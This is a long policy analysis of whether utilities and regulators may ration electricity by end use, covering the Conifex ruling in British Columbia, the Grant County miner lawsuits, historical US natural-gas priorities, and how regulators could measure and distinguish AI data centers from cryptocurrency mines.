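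Conifex's two sites would together have used about 2.5 million MWh a year, almost half the expected output of the Site C dam, which cost about 16 billion Canadian dollars. None of BC Hydro's existing customers used more than 1 million MWh at a single site in 2022. The courts compared that single-site figure with the total for both Conifex sites, which overstates the gap. But each Conifex site alone would have used about 1.25 million MWh, more than any existing customer's site.

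Conifex asked the courts to strike down the cabinet's order for three reasons:

- The cabinet could only tell the commission to use powers it already had, and the commission had no power to allow discrimination based on end use.
- The order defeated the purpose of the Utilities Commission Act, which requires a monopoly to serve all its customers without undue discrimination.
- The commission could suspend a utility's duty to serve only after a hearing, and it had not held one.

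A trial judge dismissed the case in February 2024. Riley (2025), writing for a unanimous three-judge court in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, rejected the company's appeal. The court rejected the company's first argument on two grounds, either of which would have been enough.

### The first ground: consumption that affects costs

The court first considered whether the pause was undue discrimination at all. It reviewed earlier decisions from Canadian courts and the province's utility regulator:

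| Decision | Different treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 1893 | The city denied federal buildings a discount on water | Unlawful |
| Hamilton, 1907 | The city charged distilleries more for water | Unlawful, because no statute authorized it |
| Cornwall, 1951 | The city cut off water to a rendering plant, which processes animal remains, because the public objected to its fumes | Unlawful, because the statute allowed a cutoff only for unpaid bills |
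| British Columbia, 1972 | BC Hydro demanded deposits from customers whose finances looked weak | Unlawful, because it depended on personal finances |
| British Columbia, 2015 | BC Hydro proposed a separate rate for ships using power in port | Allowed, because these customers had distinctive features |
| British Columbia, 2017 | A group proposed lower rates for people with low incomes | Rejected, because it depended on personal circumstances |

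Conifex relied on cases like those of the distillery and the rendering plant, where a city had singled out a business for what it did. BC Hydro replied that nobody in those cases had defended the different treatment on cost grounds. Riley concluded that different terms can be lawful when a group's electricity use is distinctive and affects costs or the wider economy.

Towns that want to restrict AI still face legal risk under the older cases. A city that cut off an AI data center because residents disliked AI would be acting much like Cornwall, and would need a statute allowing it. The 1972 case could also expose rules about financial risk to legal challenge. AEP Ohio demands collateral only from data center companies without strong credit ratings, which resembles what the British Columbia court rejected. Requiring a per-megawatt deposit from every large customer would avoid that comparison.

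The court found enough evidence that mining was distinctive. Mines ran almost constantly and used vast amounts of power, and BC Hydro had received an unprecedented number of requests that its 2021 plan had not anticipated. The trial judge accepted an estimate that the requested mines would have used 16 million MWh a year, as much as 1.5 million homes use.

Conifex argued that it could not raise anyone else's costs because, under the existing rules, a new industrial customer paid for the equipment it needed and BC Hydro did not have to connect the customer until the system was ready. Riley faulted Conifex for assuming an unlimited supply of electricity and for considering only the cost of connecting a mine and carrying power to it. Higher total demand could still force BC Hydro to make unplanned investments and could raise rates for everyone.

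That answer is convincing about size but less so about mining. A steady load is normally cheaper to serve per MWh. The Cedar LNG plant will also add to total demand, and the province has helped pay for its connection. BC Hydro expected to have surplus energy until about 2031. It worried about the miners partly because it wanted to save that surplus for replacing fossil fuels, so the cost argument included a judgment about which uses should come first.

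### The second ground: the cabinet's wider powers

The court also accepted the government's broader argument that, although the Utilities Commission must follow the criteria in its statute, the cabinet is responsible for energy policy and can direct the commission for other reasons. According to Riley, the cabinet could order a pause "for any number of policy reasons" that did not conflict with the broader aims of the Utilities Commission Act.

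This also answered Conifex's second argument. The court found that the act has wider aims than preventing discrimination, such as meeting the public's present and future energy needs, so even if the pause had been undue discrimination, it would not necessarily have been inconsistent with the act as a whole.

The commission held no hearing, but the court pointed out that the commission must obey the cabinet's directions despite nearly all the act's other provisions, so a hearing could not have changed the order.

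The second ground gives politicians far more freedom than the first, which requires evidence that a group of customers affects the power system in a distinctive way. Under the second, the government might pause service to an industry because it employs few people, provided that the pause still serves the public's energy needs. But this ground depends on the cabinet's unusual power to direct the regulator, so a utility in another province or an American state could not rely on it without a similar law.

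The court also applied a lenient standard, asking whether the cabinet's view of its own powers was reasonable. It did not consider whether the pause was wise or would work. It therefore did not decide for itself that mines belong in a separate class. Under the act, the commission decides, as a question of fact, whether a difference in service is unduly discriminatory.

### What the ruling leaves open

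The trial judge had said that the cabinet could order a pause but would need legislation for a "complete moratorium", apparently meaning a halt with no planned end. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that he did not say when a pause would become a moratorium. He also left "for another day" whether the cabinet could discriminate as broadly as the government claimed. The appeal court largely accepted the government's position on discrimination. It mentioned the judge's view on moratoriums only in a footnote, without saying whether he was right.

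That issue became less important in May 2024, when the legislature expressly authorized the cabinet to regulate electricity service for cryptocurrency mining. The permanent ban of 2025 is based on that power. *Conifex* upheld a temporary pause under an older law, so it did not decide whether the permanent ban is lawful.

In May 2024, Conifex told BC Hydro that it would use the two sites for AI and machine learning instead of mining. It wanted the same 300 MW there and argued that its applications could continue unchanged. BC Hydro replied that both projects had been at a very early stage and that it might be impossible to restore their old places in the queue. Riley left that dispute to the Utilities Commission.

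The court's first ground would apply equally if Conifex switched from mining to AI. At the same 95% load factor, AI servers would still use 2.5 million MWh a year, BC Hydro would be just as unprepared for the demand, and other customers would face the same risk of higher rates. Those effects justify refusing both projects or neither, so a utility that wants to refuse only the mine needs another reason.

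A regulator could look for other differences between miners and AI companies that affect cost. Miners can leave more easily, but they can also shut down more easily during a shortage. The court did not rely on either difference. A regulator that relied on one would need evidence about the specific projects it was considering, since an AI company with one short-term tenant could be riskier than an established miner.

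Legislation can treat cryptocurrency mining and AI differently without this evidence, as British Columbia's now does. The province bans large new cryptocurrency mines but lets AI data centers compete for a fixed amount of power. Conifex's two sites, at 150 MW each, would probably have to compete if they were AI projects. Projects of that size are exempt only if they had already reached the second of three connection stages, and both sites were still in the first when the pause began. They would also exceed the limit of 145 MW per site.

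Provincial politicians can also change these priorities. On December 4, Cruickshank (2026) reported in *B.C.’s data centres are getting tangled up in politics and protests* that BC Hydro had received 15 applications for almost 800 MW but had not yet announced the winners. The provincial election had delayed the decision, and the new Conservative government was prioritizing mineral mines and LNG plants.

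### The Grant County lawsuits

Miners in Grant County, Washington, sued their public utility district (PUD) in December 2018 over its higher rate for "evolving industries". They asked a federal court to block the rate before it took effect in April 2019, but Peterson (2019) refused in *Blocktree Props., LLC v. Pub. Util. Dist. No. 2 of Grant Cnty*.

In Washington, electricity rates must be fair and nondiscriminatory, but courts presume they are reasonable unless the customer proves otherwise. A public utility district (PUD) can charge classes of customers different prices if it has a reasonable basis for the classes and treats everyone within each class equally. It must be able to explain how and why it set a price, but it does not need mathematical precision.

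The miners' expert argued that their electricity use did not justify a separate class. He said data centers, farm businesses and makers of polysilicon, a material for solar panels and chips, posed similar risks without paying the higher rate. Peterson replied that the miners were combining traits from several industries and ignoring the PUD's main reason, the sudden surge in requests from miners. The PUD had also said that mines employ few people and can move easily, though the miners disputed the second point. A surge of requests from AI companies could give a PUD much the same reason to create a new class for those companies.

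The miners also objected to the price. They calculated that they would pay 31% more than it cost to serve them, while households paid 30% less than their own cost. The PUD said the extra money would cover a transmission upgrade that miners would make necessary in 2021 instead of 2026, additional wear on equipment, and the risk that miners would leave. The PUD had assumed miners would add 200 MW, well below the 313 MW in their formal applications.

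Peterson accepted this explanation, even though the PUD had not yet seen the wear it was charging for. The miners had found no law against basing a rate on projected costs. Mining load in the county averaged only 22.5 MW in 2020, about a ninth of the 200 MW of new load the PUD had expected. The judge's approach allows a forecast to count as reasonable even if it later proves badly wrong. Grant PUD's staff had recommended checking each year whether an industry still belonged in the class. Other utilities could reduce the harm from bad forecasts by reviewing their prices annually too.

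Some of the miners had been customers long before the surge and thought newcomers should pay for it. The PUD had considered letting these earlier customers keep their old rate but concluded that this would be "legally untenable". The judge thought the PUD was probably right, because miners in the same class would then have paid different prices.

In the 2019 ruling, the court decided only that the miners were unlikely to win and had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling that November. Internet Cases' *Ninth Circuit won’t stop electricity cost increase for blockchain companies* reports that the miners had not provided competent evidence that the rate would put them out of business. Losing money did not count as irreparable harm, because a court could compensate them for it later.

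In March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington ended the case without a trial. It dismissed the federal claims permanently:

- **Due process:** the miners had no property right to a particular rate, and setting rates is a legislative act that does not require an individual hearing.
- **Interstate commerce:** the rate treated miners from Washington and other states alike, and the Constitution does not protect an industry's profits.
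- **Federal Power Act:** the section that the miners cited does not let customers sue, and leaves enforcement to federal and state regulators.

The court did not decide whether the rate was discriminatory under Washington law. With no federal claims left, it dismissed the state claims without ruling on them, so the miners could file them again in another court.

A year later, in *Cytline, LLC v. Public Utility District No. 2* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment but corrected part of the reasoning. It held that customers of Washington's public utilities have a protected interest in rates that are not arbitrary. The miners still lost because the PUD had given them notice, held eleven public hearings and let them comment. The decision does not bind later courts and did not settle the state-law discrimination claim.

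Grant PUD thus won at every stage, but no court made a final ruling on whether its rate was unduly discriminatory. The lawsuits suggest that a careful public process can survive a federal challenge, but they do not establish that a utility may charge more for computation it considers less useful.

### Right-to-mine laws

Arkansas and Montana passed laws in 2023 to protect miners from special restrictions. The Arkansas Data Centers Act barred local governments from imposing requirements on mining businesses that did not also apply to data centers, and from rezoning land to discriminate against miners. Montana also limited local restrictions and barred its utility regulator from setting discriminatory electricity rates for mining.

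The Arkansas law made data centers the standard for how mines could be treated. A town could still limit noise from mines, but no more strictly than it limited noise from data centers. If a state extended this principle to electricity rates, Chelan County's 2018 decision to single out miners would conflict with it, but the county's 2023 decision to put miners and data centers in one class would not.

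Neither state gave miners a right to unlimited cheap power. Arkansas required them to pay the applicable utility rates and to avoid straining the utility's generation or transmission. How far Montana's law protects miners depends on what counts as discriminatory. If regulators compare a miner's price with the cost of serving it, a higher rate that reflects that cost can be lawful, as it can under the ordinary test. If they instead compare the price with what other industries pay, almost any special rate for miners would be in doubt.

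The Arkansas legislature weakened its protections for cryptocurrency miners within about a year of passing them. After residents near several mines complained about noise, in 2024 it imposed rules specifically on mines, requiring them to reduce noise and obtain state permits. It also restored some local authority over mines and barred certain foreign nationals and companies from owning them.

### How the United States ranked uses of natural gas

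American regulators have more experience ranking uses of natural gas than uses of electricity. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, once refused to let a pipeline carry gas from Texas to Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric utility. Consolidated Edison wanted to burn the gas under boilers, which the commission considered an inferior use because other fuels would also work. The utility argued that gas would reduce air pollution. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal and confirmed that the commission could consider end use.

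Ranking became common during the gas shortages of the 1970s, when interstate pipelines could not deliver all the gas they had promised. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the commission could control these cuts, even for factories that bought directly from a pipeline. The next year, the commission published an order of priority. In simplified form, it protected customers in this order:

1. Homes and small businesses.
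2. Larger commercial customers, and factories that needed gas as a raw material, for an industrial process or to protect their equipment.
3. Most other industrial users.
4. Large industrial boilers that could burn another fuel, and customers who had agreed to interruptible service.

The Natural Gas Act prohibited undue preference, so the commission needed a reason to treat these customers differently. It relied largely on whether they could switch to another fuel. A federal appeals court ruled in 1974 that the list was only a statement of policy, so the commission still had to justify using it in each pipeline's case.

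Congress set its own priorities for gas customers in the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, which put homes, small businesses, schools and hospitals first, followed by essential agricultural uses and then essential industrial processes. A companion law, the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act, restricted gas in new power plants and large boilers. It also prohibited most outdoor decorative gas lighting, with exemptions for places such as historic sites. Congress repealed the main restrictions on power plants and boilers in 1987, after the shortage had ended.

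These rules mostly ranked customers by how much harm they would suffer without gas and how easily they could use something else, rather than by whether a factory made something worthwhile. The limit on decorative lighting came closest to treating a use as frivolous, but owners of gas lamps could switch to electric ones.

A similar ranking for computing might put a hospital's live AI services ahead of both AI training and cryptocurrency mining, because those two can pause without immediately endangering patients. The same reasoning would give less support to ranking all AI above all mining. The gas priorities dealt mainly with cuts during a shortage, whereas most disputes over AI data centers are about new connections. The 1961 case and the 1978 limits on new boilers are closer precedents for those disputes. In both, Congress granted the authority to consider end use, and a local electric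 utility would need similar authority from its own legislature.

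## Can regulators tell one computation from another?

An inspector can recognize a Bitcoin mine by its machines but cannot tell from the machines what an AI data center is being used for. The same chips can train a model to read X-rays one week and a model to place advertisements the next. A single building may run medical research, advertising and chatbots for different tenants within the same hour. A rule based on what the computers are used for therefore needs evidence that regulators can collect and keep up to date. Mining companies are already converting their sites and grid connections to AI, which takes those sites outside any rule that names only mining.

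### What an inspector can observe

Bitcoin mining machines contain chips that compute only one hash function. An inspector who finds racks of them knows what they do and can estimate their electricity use by counting them. A thousand Antminer S21 XPs, at about 3.6 kilowatts each, draw about 3.6 megawatts.

Regulators can learn much less about a computation from knowing that it runs on graphics processors. Ethereum's miners moved theirs to other coins in 2022, and similar chips can train AI models, render films or simulate the weather. An equipment list could still help British Columbia apply its 10% test for AI data centers if the operator meters its AI servers separately, but it would not show what those servers were computing.

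At a large site with a single use, a fast enough meter could distinguish the steady power draw of a Bitcoin mine from the sudden swings of AI training. But batteries can hide the swings, and at a shared site the utility's main meter records only the tenants' combined demand. Meters also can't reliably distinguish training a medical model from training an advertising model, because both involve the same kind of arithmetic and can produce the same pattern of power use.

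Regulators face similar limits when they monitor network traffic. Chinese officials hoped to identify miners by their messages to mining pools, which can reveal a miner unless the miner routes them through another country. An AI training job may need little outside traffic once its data has arrived, while a live AI service constantly exchanges encrypted messages with its users. An observer could tell that the site was serving the public, but not whether users were seeking medical advice or planning a holiday.

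### What only the operator knows

Customer contracts and billing records come closer to showing what the computing is for. A cloud company records which customer used which chips and for how long, so an auditor could calculate each customer's share of the computing. But the customer's identity may not reveal the purpose, because a hospital may rent servers for marketing, and a customer may resell its computing time.

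The company that pays the power bill may also be several steps away from the final user. IREN, which is moving from Bitcoin mining to renting out AI computing, expects an average of $1.94 billion a year from a contract with Microsoft, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Microsoft can use that computing itself or sell it to customers. To learn what the computing was for, a regulator would need records from both companies and perhaps from Microsoft's customers.

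A sworn declaration is much cheaper to collect, and it gives the regulator grounds for a penalty if the customer lies. Its value depends on the chance that someone will check. In Québec, a lot of money could soon depend on how a site is classified. In February 2026 the provincial utility proposed charging 13 Canadian cents per kWh for data centers above 5 MW and 19.5 cents for cryptocurrency mining, according to Decoder.ca's *Hydro-Québec Targets Data Centre Power Rates* (2026). For a 10 MW site with a 95% load factor, the difference comes to:

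83,220 MWh × $65 = 5.4 million Canadian dollars a year

If inspectors had a one-in-five chance of catching a false declaration each year, the fine would have to exceed $27 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Inspectors could probably catch false declarations about Bitcoin mining more often than that, because one visit would expose the machines. They would find it much harder to disprove an AI company's claim that its work was research.

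The proposed rates are not yet in force. The energy regulator's list of documents in the case, *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (Régie de l'énergie, 2026), shows that hearings were still leading to new requests for information on November 24.

### When a mine becomes an AI data center

IREN has three sites in British Columbia with a combined grid supply of about 160 MW. In the last quarter of 2025, it wrote down the value of its mining hardware by $31.8 million because it was replacing specialized Bitcoin mining chips (ASICs) with graphics processors (GPUs) for AI across the province. IREN estimated that about 63,000 GPUs there would eventually bring in $1.5 billion a year, so the write-down was about 2% of that. At two of the sites, "ASICs are coming out of those data centers, and GPUs are going in," according to an earnings call transcript published by Equibles.

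That 160 MW is more than half of the 300 MW of new capacity that British Columbia is offering AI data centers over two years through a competition. IREN began its conversion before the competition opened. The Energy Mag reported that the company plans further expansions at all three sites in 2027 to use their spare power.

Bitfarms, another mining company, is at an earlier stage. In its *Demande d'intervention* (2026), filed in March in the Québec rate case, the company reported 170 MW in operation at eight sites in the province and said it aimed to build and run AI data centers. Under its new name, Keel Infrastructure, it will focus on leasing sites with secured power to large computing customers, according to The Block's *Bitfarms stock rises 5% after posting $284 million net loss*. It expects its first AI revenue as early as 2027. Once it leases out a site, the company that holds the power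 contract may no longer run the computers.

A rule that covers only mining stops applying to a site when the last mining machine leaves, even if the site uses as much power as before. That may be acceptable if the government objected to mining itself, but if it was worried about a power shortage, replacing the mine with an AI data center can make the shortage worse. A 100 MW mine would draw 5 MW during a shortage if it cut its demand as far as ERCOT expects mines to when prices are high, while an AI data center on the same connection might draw close to 100 MW.

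Governments also have to decide whether a site approved for mining keeps its right to electricity when it converts to AI. If it does, the miner can get ahead of AI companies that have waited years for a connection. If the miner has to reapply, its equipment may sit idle while officials decide. Conifex ran into this problem when it changed its plans from mining to AI before building anything and asked to keep its place in BC Hydro's queue.

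Québec mostly ties a customer's right to electricity to how the customer will use it. Mining projects of 50 kilowatts or more need government authorization before they can get a contract at the mining rate, according to Hydro-Québec. A draft regulation would add up the power a customer had received over the previous four years for the same site and use, according to RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution*. This would prevent miners from splitting a large request into small ones to avoid the threshold. The mining rate also includes a separate price for electricity used beyond the authorized amount or for another purpose, according to Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026).

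Hydro-Québec (2026) calls itself a pioneer in setting rates for one particular use. Bitfarms questions whether data centers need their own rate class and objects that such a class resembles pricing by use. Yet the proposed rates would reward a company for converting a large mine to AI, because its electricity price would fall by a third.

### What counts as "primarily"

New York's 2026 pause on permits exempts data centers "primarily used for" research and a few other purposes. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), mentions no method or period for measuring the share of a data center's use that counts toward the exemption, though either choice can change whether the data center qualifies.

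Suppose a 60 MW site reserves 25 MW for medical research and 35 MW for a commercial chatbot. Research accounts for 42% of the capacity, so the site fails a test based on megawatts. If the research servers run at a 95% load factor and the chatbot's at 60%, research uses 208,050 MWh a year and the chatbot uses 183,960 MWh. The site passes a test based on electricity use, because research accounts for 53% of the total.

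If the owner rents the research servers to an advertising company from July onward, research falls to 27% of the year's electricity. An audit covering only January to June would still find 53%. A longer audit period is fairer to a site whose training jobs last for months, but it lets an owner break the rule for longer before anyone notices.

Regulators also have to decide who does the measuring. The utility can read the main meter, but only the operator has records of each customer's jobs. A state environmental department that issues permits may have no staff who can check those records. It could require an outside audit, although an auditor chosen and paid by the operator would have a reason to be lenient.

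When a site's use changes, officials need a suitable response. A permit granted before construction gives them little control over later use unless it has continuing conditions. Disconnecting a site because its research share had fallen to 45% would also cut off the research the exemption was meant to protect. Charging the site more for electricity until the share recovered would do less damage.

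Inspectors can apply Québec's mining rate without measuring what share of a building's electricity goes to mining. The rate applies to a contract that supplies electricity "in whole or in part" for mining, if the customer has at least 50 kilowatts of equipment for that use. Inspectors would only have to find fourteen recent Bitcoin machines to meet that threshold. Read literally, however, the rule could put an entire 10 MW AI data center on the mining rate because of equipment that makes up 0.5% of its load. An owner could probably avoid this with a separate contract for the mining machines.

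DLA Piper describes a broader New York bill with similar exemptions and a general threshold of 1 MW. The bill passed in June 2026 but was still under consideration in July. Many more hospitals and universities run 1 MW computer rooms than run 50 MW data centers, so more of the exempt sites would serve a single institution and be easy to classify.

### How the federal survey of miners collapsed

In 2024 the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, tried to collect data directly from miners. On January 24 it asked the White House budget office for emergency approval of a mandatory survey, Form EIA-862, and got it within days. The survey covered 82 mining companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). The companies had to respond first by February 23 and then every month.

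Emergency approval allowed the EIA to skip the usual public comment period. The agency argued that a rising bitcoin price could increase mining during a cold snap, when electricity demand was already high. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on February 22. According to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024), they replied that miners are among the first customers to cut demand in cold weather.

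A federal court temporarily blocked the survey the next day. The government withdrew it and settled on March 1, agreeing to destroy any answers it had received and to seek public comment before trying to collect similar data. The court never made a final ruling on whether the emergency was genuine, and the settlement left the EIA free to survey miners through the normal process.

### What officials now collect on data centers

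The EIA has moved more slowly with data centers. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington State and the Washington, DC area, where EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies. Each company had to report on only one site. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency defined a data center by the equipment inside it, so the definition does not depend on what the computers do.

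On November 27, the EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual national survey of data centers designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year at a total cost of about $1.16 million, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Each response would take about nine hours and cost about $827. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the EIA plans to run the survey that year.

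The survey would improve national estimates but would not help a utility check what one customer does. The EIA would publish only combined figures, and the confidentiality law it cites restricts the answers to statistical use.

Better statistics could correct a misleading trend in reported data center electricity use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites an estimate that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. Converting a 100 MW mine into an AI data center with a 95% load factor adds 832,200 MWh to such an annual estimate, even if the site uses no more electricity than before.

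Congress may also require utilities to report on computing sites. The Senate had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by November 25, according to *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that Congress passed the bill on December 1 and that the bill requires the EIA to add computing sites to an existing form.

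Grid officials are collecting data for a different reason, which is that suddenly losing thousands of megawatts of demand can destabilize the grid. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid in Dominion's territory after an electrical fault, even though the utility's equipment had cleared the fault normally. Six days earlier, FERC (2026) had ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards, to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year.

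*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) reports that NERC's August draft put AI, cryptocurrency mining and other computing in one category. Owners would have to register sites of 50 MW or more that connect at high voltage and report the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of their equipment, with updates at least every 13 months. Engineers need this information to model how a site will respond to a fault. An answer such as "AI training" could be enough for them, but a regulator could not learn from it whether the model was for medicine or advertising.

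### Errors and enforcement costs

| Rule | What regulators must establish | Likely errors | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies only to Bitcoin mining | Whether specialized machines are present | Misses mines that convert to AI | Occasional site visits |
| Applies if AI uses at least 10% of the electricity | How much power the AI servers use | Covers mostly conventional sites; may count graphics processors that do other work | Equipment lists and separate meters |
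| Exempts sites used primarily for research | Each customer's purpose and share over a set period | Exempts commercial work that the owner describes as research | Repeated audits of confidential records |
| Applies at 50 MW or more | Peak demand or contracted capacity | Treats different uses alike; misses projects split into smaller ones | Existing meters, plus checks on ownership |

The paperwork for a purpose-based rule need not cost much. Even at ten times the EIA's estimate, reporting would cost a site about $8,000 a year, far less than the 5.4 million Canadian dollars at stake in the Québec example. It would be harder to get access to customers' confidential records and to settle disputes over what counts as research, and smaller regulators may lack the staff for either.

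Enforcing size-based rules also takes some investigation. A developer could split a 98 MW project into two 49 MW sites under different company names, and meter readings would not show that the sites have the same owner. Regulators can usually find the owner in land records and company filings, without examining what the sites compute.

Rules that require a project to be ready to build are also easy to administer. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes minimum standards for a project's maturity as "simple to mandate, low burden to comply". It lists them separately from contests that reserve scarce power for strategically important projects.

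The main weakness of a size-based rule is that a 60 MW cancer research center has to wait as long as a 60 MW data center running a chatbot, and better measurement can't fix this. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting hospitals and universities that run their own computers. A private company doing the same research would still have to wait, but regulators could apply the exemption using public records alone.

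## Should the social value of a computation decide who gets power?

Governments often have good reasons to treat large electricity customers differently, but most of those reasons do not require judging whether a computation is worthwhile. That judgment is easiest to defend when a public utility does not have enough cheap power for every customer who wants it. Even then, officials can rank broad uses, such as hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, more confidently than they can rank individual AI models.

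### Four judgments

Officials who restrict a mine or an AI data center may be making any of four judgments:

| Judgment | What officials ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to others | Does serving this customer raise other people's bills or the risk of a blackout? | Ohio's minimum charges |
| Harm | Does the site cause pollution or noise that its owner does not pay for? | The emissions limit on the Greenidge power plant |
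| Local benefit | Does the area gain jobs, taxes or investment? | Part of British Columbia's scoring |
| Value of the output | Are the results of the computation worth having? | New York's exemption for research |

Only the last one concerns the value of the computation itself. Suppose a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center draw the same power at the same times, cause the same pollution, and bring a town the same jobs and tax revenue. A council that would approve only the data center must think the data center's output is worth more than the mine's.

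People who appear to be objecting to a computation's electricity use are often judging its social value. *Resistance Money* (Bailey, Rettler and Warmke, 2024), a philosophical defense of Bitcoin, says that critics who call Bitcoin wasteful misunderstand their own complaint, which is really that Bitcoin is "not useful" (quoted in Blockworks' *Why we need philosophers to explain bitcoin*).

Campaigners have mostly argued about costs, harm and local benefit. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objects in *Managing the Growing Energy Demands of Datacenters and Crypto Mining* that both industries raise other customers' bills, add pollution and create few good local jobs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* for a temporary national halt to new data centers, regardless of what the computers do. The institute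 also points out in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* that local halts can push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections.

The industries' defenders have asked for equal treatment. In 2022, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Policy Brief on New York Cryptocurrency Mining* recommended that the state treat mining as a special type of data center. The large technology companies likewise wanted Ohio to apply the same terms to data centers and factories. The critics want much stricter rules, but none of these proposals would have officials compare the value of different computations.

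### When cheap power runs short

A utility that sells power below the market price must choose among customers by some rule other than price. Plattsburgh's quota of cheap hydropower, for example, could not meet everyone's demand in winter. The utility can serve applicants in the order they apply, hold a lottery or choose by purpose. Serving them in order favors developers who hear about the cheap power early and can afford to file speculative requests.

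Voters also have some claim to decide how to use the dams they own. A city that owns land can build a playground there instead of leasing it to the highest bidder, and residents who disagree can vote out the council. By the same reasoning, an elected utility board could reserve cheap hydropower for households and sell computing companies power at the market price.

This argument supports choosing who gets a discount, but it gives less support to refusing a customer who would pay the full cost of new supply, unless the grid cannot serve everyone. It is also weaker when a private monopoly supplies the power, because customers cannot vote out its managers.

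### Why more mining does not mean more service

A town can rank mining below other uses without taking a position on whether Bitcoin is good for the world, because a miner's income depends on its share of the network's computing power. *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018) explains that a miner who owns n of the network's N units of computing power can expect to earn n/N of the prize for each block. A miner with 1% of the total can expect $2,500 from a $250,000 prize. If all miners double their computing power, each still has the same share, and the network still processes about 2,000 transactions per block.

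Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, starts his critique of Bitcoin from this contest. New miners keep joining as long as they can make a profit, so in the long run:

Computing power × cost per unit = prize per block

Economists call bitcoin mining a rent-seeking tournament, in which competitors spend money to win a prize without making it larger. If the industry's total spending equals the prize, a town that turns away a mine has almost no effect on people who pay with bitcoin, because other miners expand to make up the difference.

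Bailey and colleagues reply that the spending buys security. Anyone who controlled most of the network's computing power could buy something, erase the payment from the ledger and spend the same coins again. Honest miners make such an attack expensive. Bailey and colleagues compare them to the guards at Fort Knox, the US gold depository, who have never had to stop a robbery because their presence deters robbers.

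Budish accepts that mining provides security but considers it an extremely costly way to do so. To deter an attacker, the network needs:

Prize per block > possible gain from an attack ÷ (A × t)

Here A is the attacker's computing power divided by that of the honest miners, and t is the length of the attack in blocks. In Budish's main example, A × t is 20. Deterring a $1 billion theft would then require paying miners more than $50 million per block, or about every ten minutes. They received about $250,000 per block, enough to deter a theft of only $5 million. The necessary payment grows in proportion to what a thief could gain, whereas a country can deter many thefts with the same police and courts.

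Nobody has yet carried out such an attack on Bitcoin. Budish suggests this is because Bitcoin machines have no other use, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would also make the attacker's machines worthless. He estimates that the network's machines are worth about $12.5 billion, or 2,500 times the $5 million above. If he is right, most of the protection comes from the price of the machines, and much less from the electricity they use. But relying on this deterrent also leaves the currency open to sabotage by anyone who would profit from its collapse.

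Other defenses concern Bitcoin as a whole. According to Nakamoto Institute's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*, blockchains sacrifice computing efficiency so that people living under different laws and cultures can take part in the same system. *Resistance Money* asks whether you would prefer a world with or without Bitcoin if you did not know who you would be in it, a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. APA Blog's *Revisiting the Philosophical Case for Bitcoin* traces this thought experiment to John Harsanyi and John Rawls.

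Critics doubt that Bitcoin is worth the power it uses. In *Arguing about bitcoin* (2024), one critic objects that making people rich only transfers wealth, while the energy can no longer be used for more direct human purposes. Nic Carter, an investor who thinks many environmental concerns about Bitcoin are exaggerated, accepts that its supporters must show that its value to society justifies the resources it uses.

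A utility doesn't have to decide whether Bitcoin is valuable, only whether one more mine would add anything. Someone who values Bitcoin highly could still refuse the mine, because the mining reward determines how much miners spend on security. But the refusal mainly frees local power for another customer, since other miners can expand.

### How far does AI resemble mining?

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) models mining as a contest in which miners together spend as much as the prize is worth. It models inference, which is running AI models for customers, as an ordinary market in which providers compete on price. When an AI provider adds servers, customers get more answers or pay less for them.

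Developing the most advanced models is closer to a contest, because part of the reward goes to whoever develops them first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under a common research limit set to maximize their joint payoff.

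These figures do not measure how much of today's AI spending goes into a race. Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and then chose the strength of the contest to match it. He also left services to customers out of the companies' payoff to isolate the race. In reality, a company that comes second can still sell its model, whereas a losing Bitcoin guess has no further use.

Governments may be racing too. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) describes countries adding computing capacity even where its near-term purpose is unclear. A local utility is badly placed to stop such a race. In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. Halving the share of computing that goes to research delays the end point only from 18 months to about 22, partly because total computing keeps growing.

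Economic theory does not settle whether companies build too much AI capacity. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives an example in which they do. At the level that owners choose, a little more capacity brings a social benefit of 0.141 and costs 0.200, so building slightly less would make people better off by saving money and reducing risk. But when the model has two sectors, expanding capacity can raise welfare.

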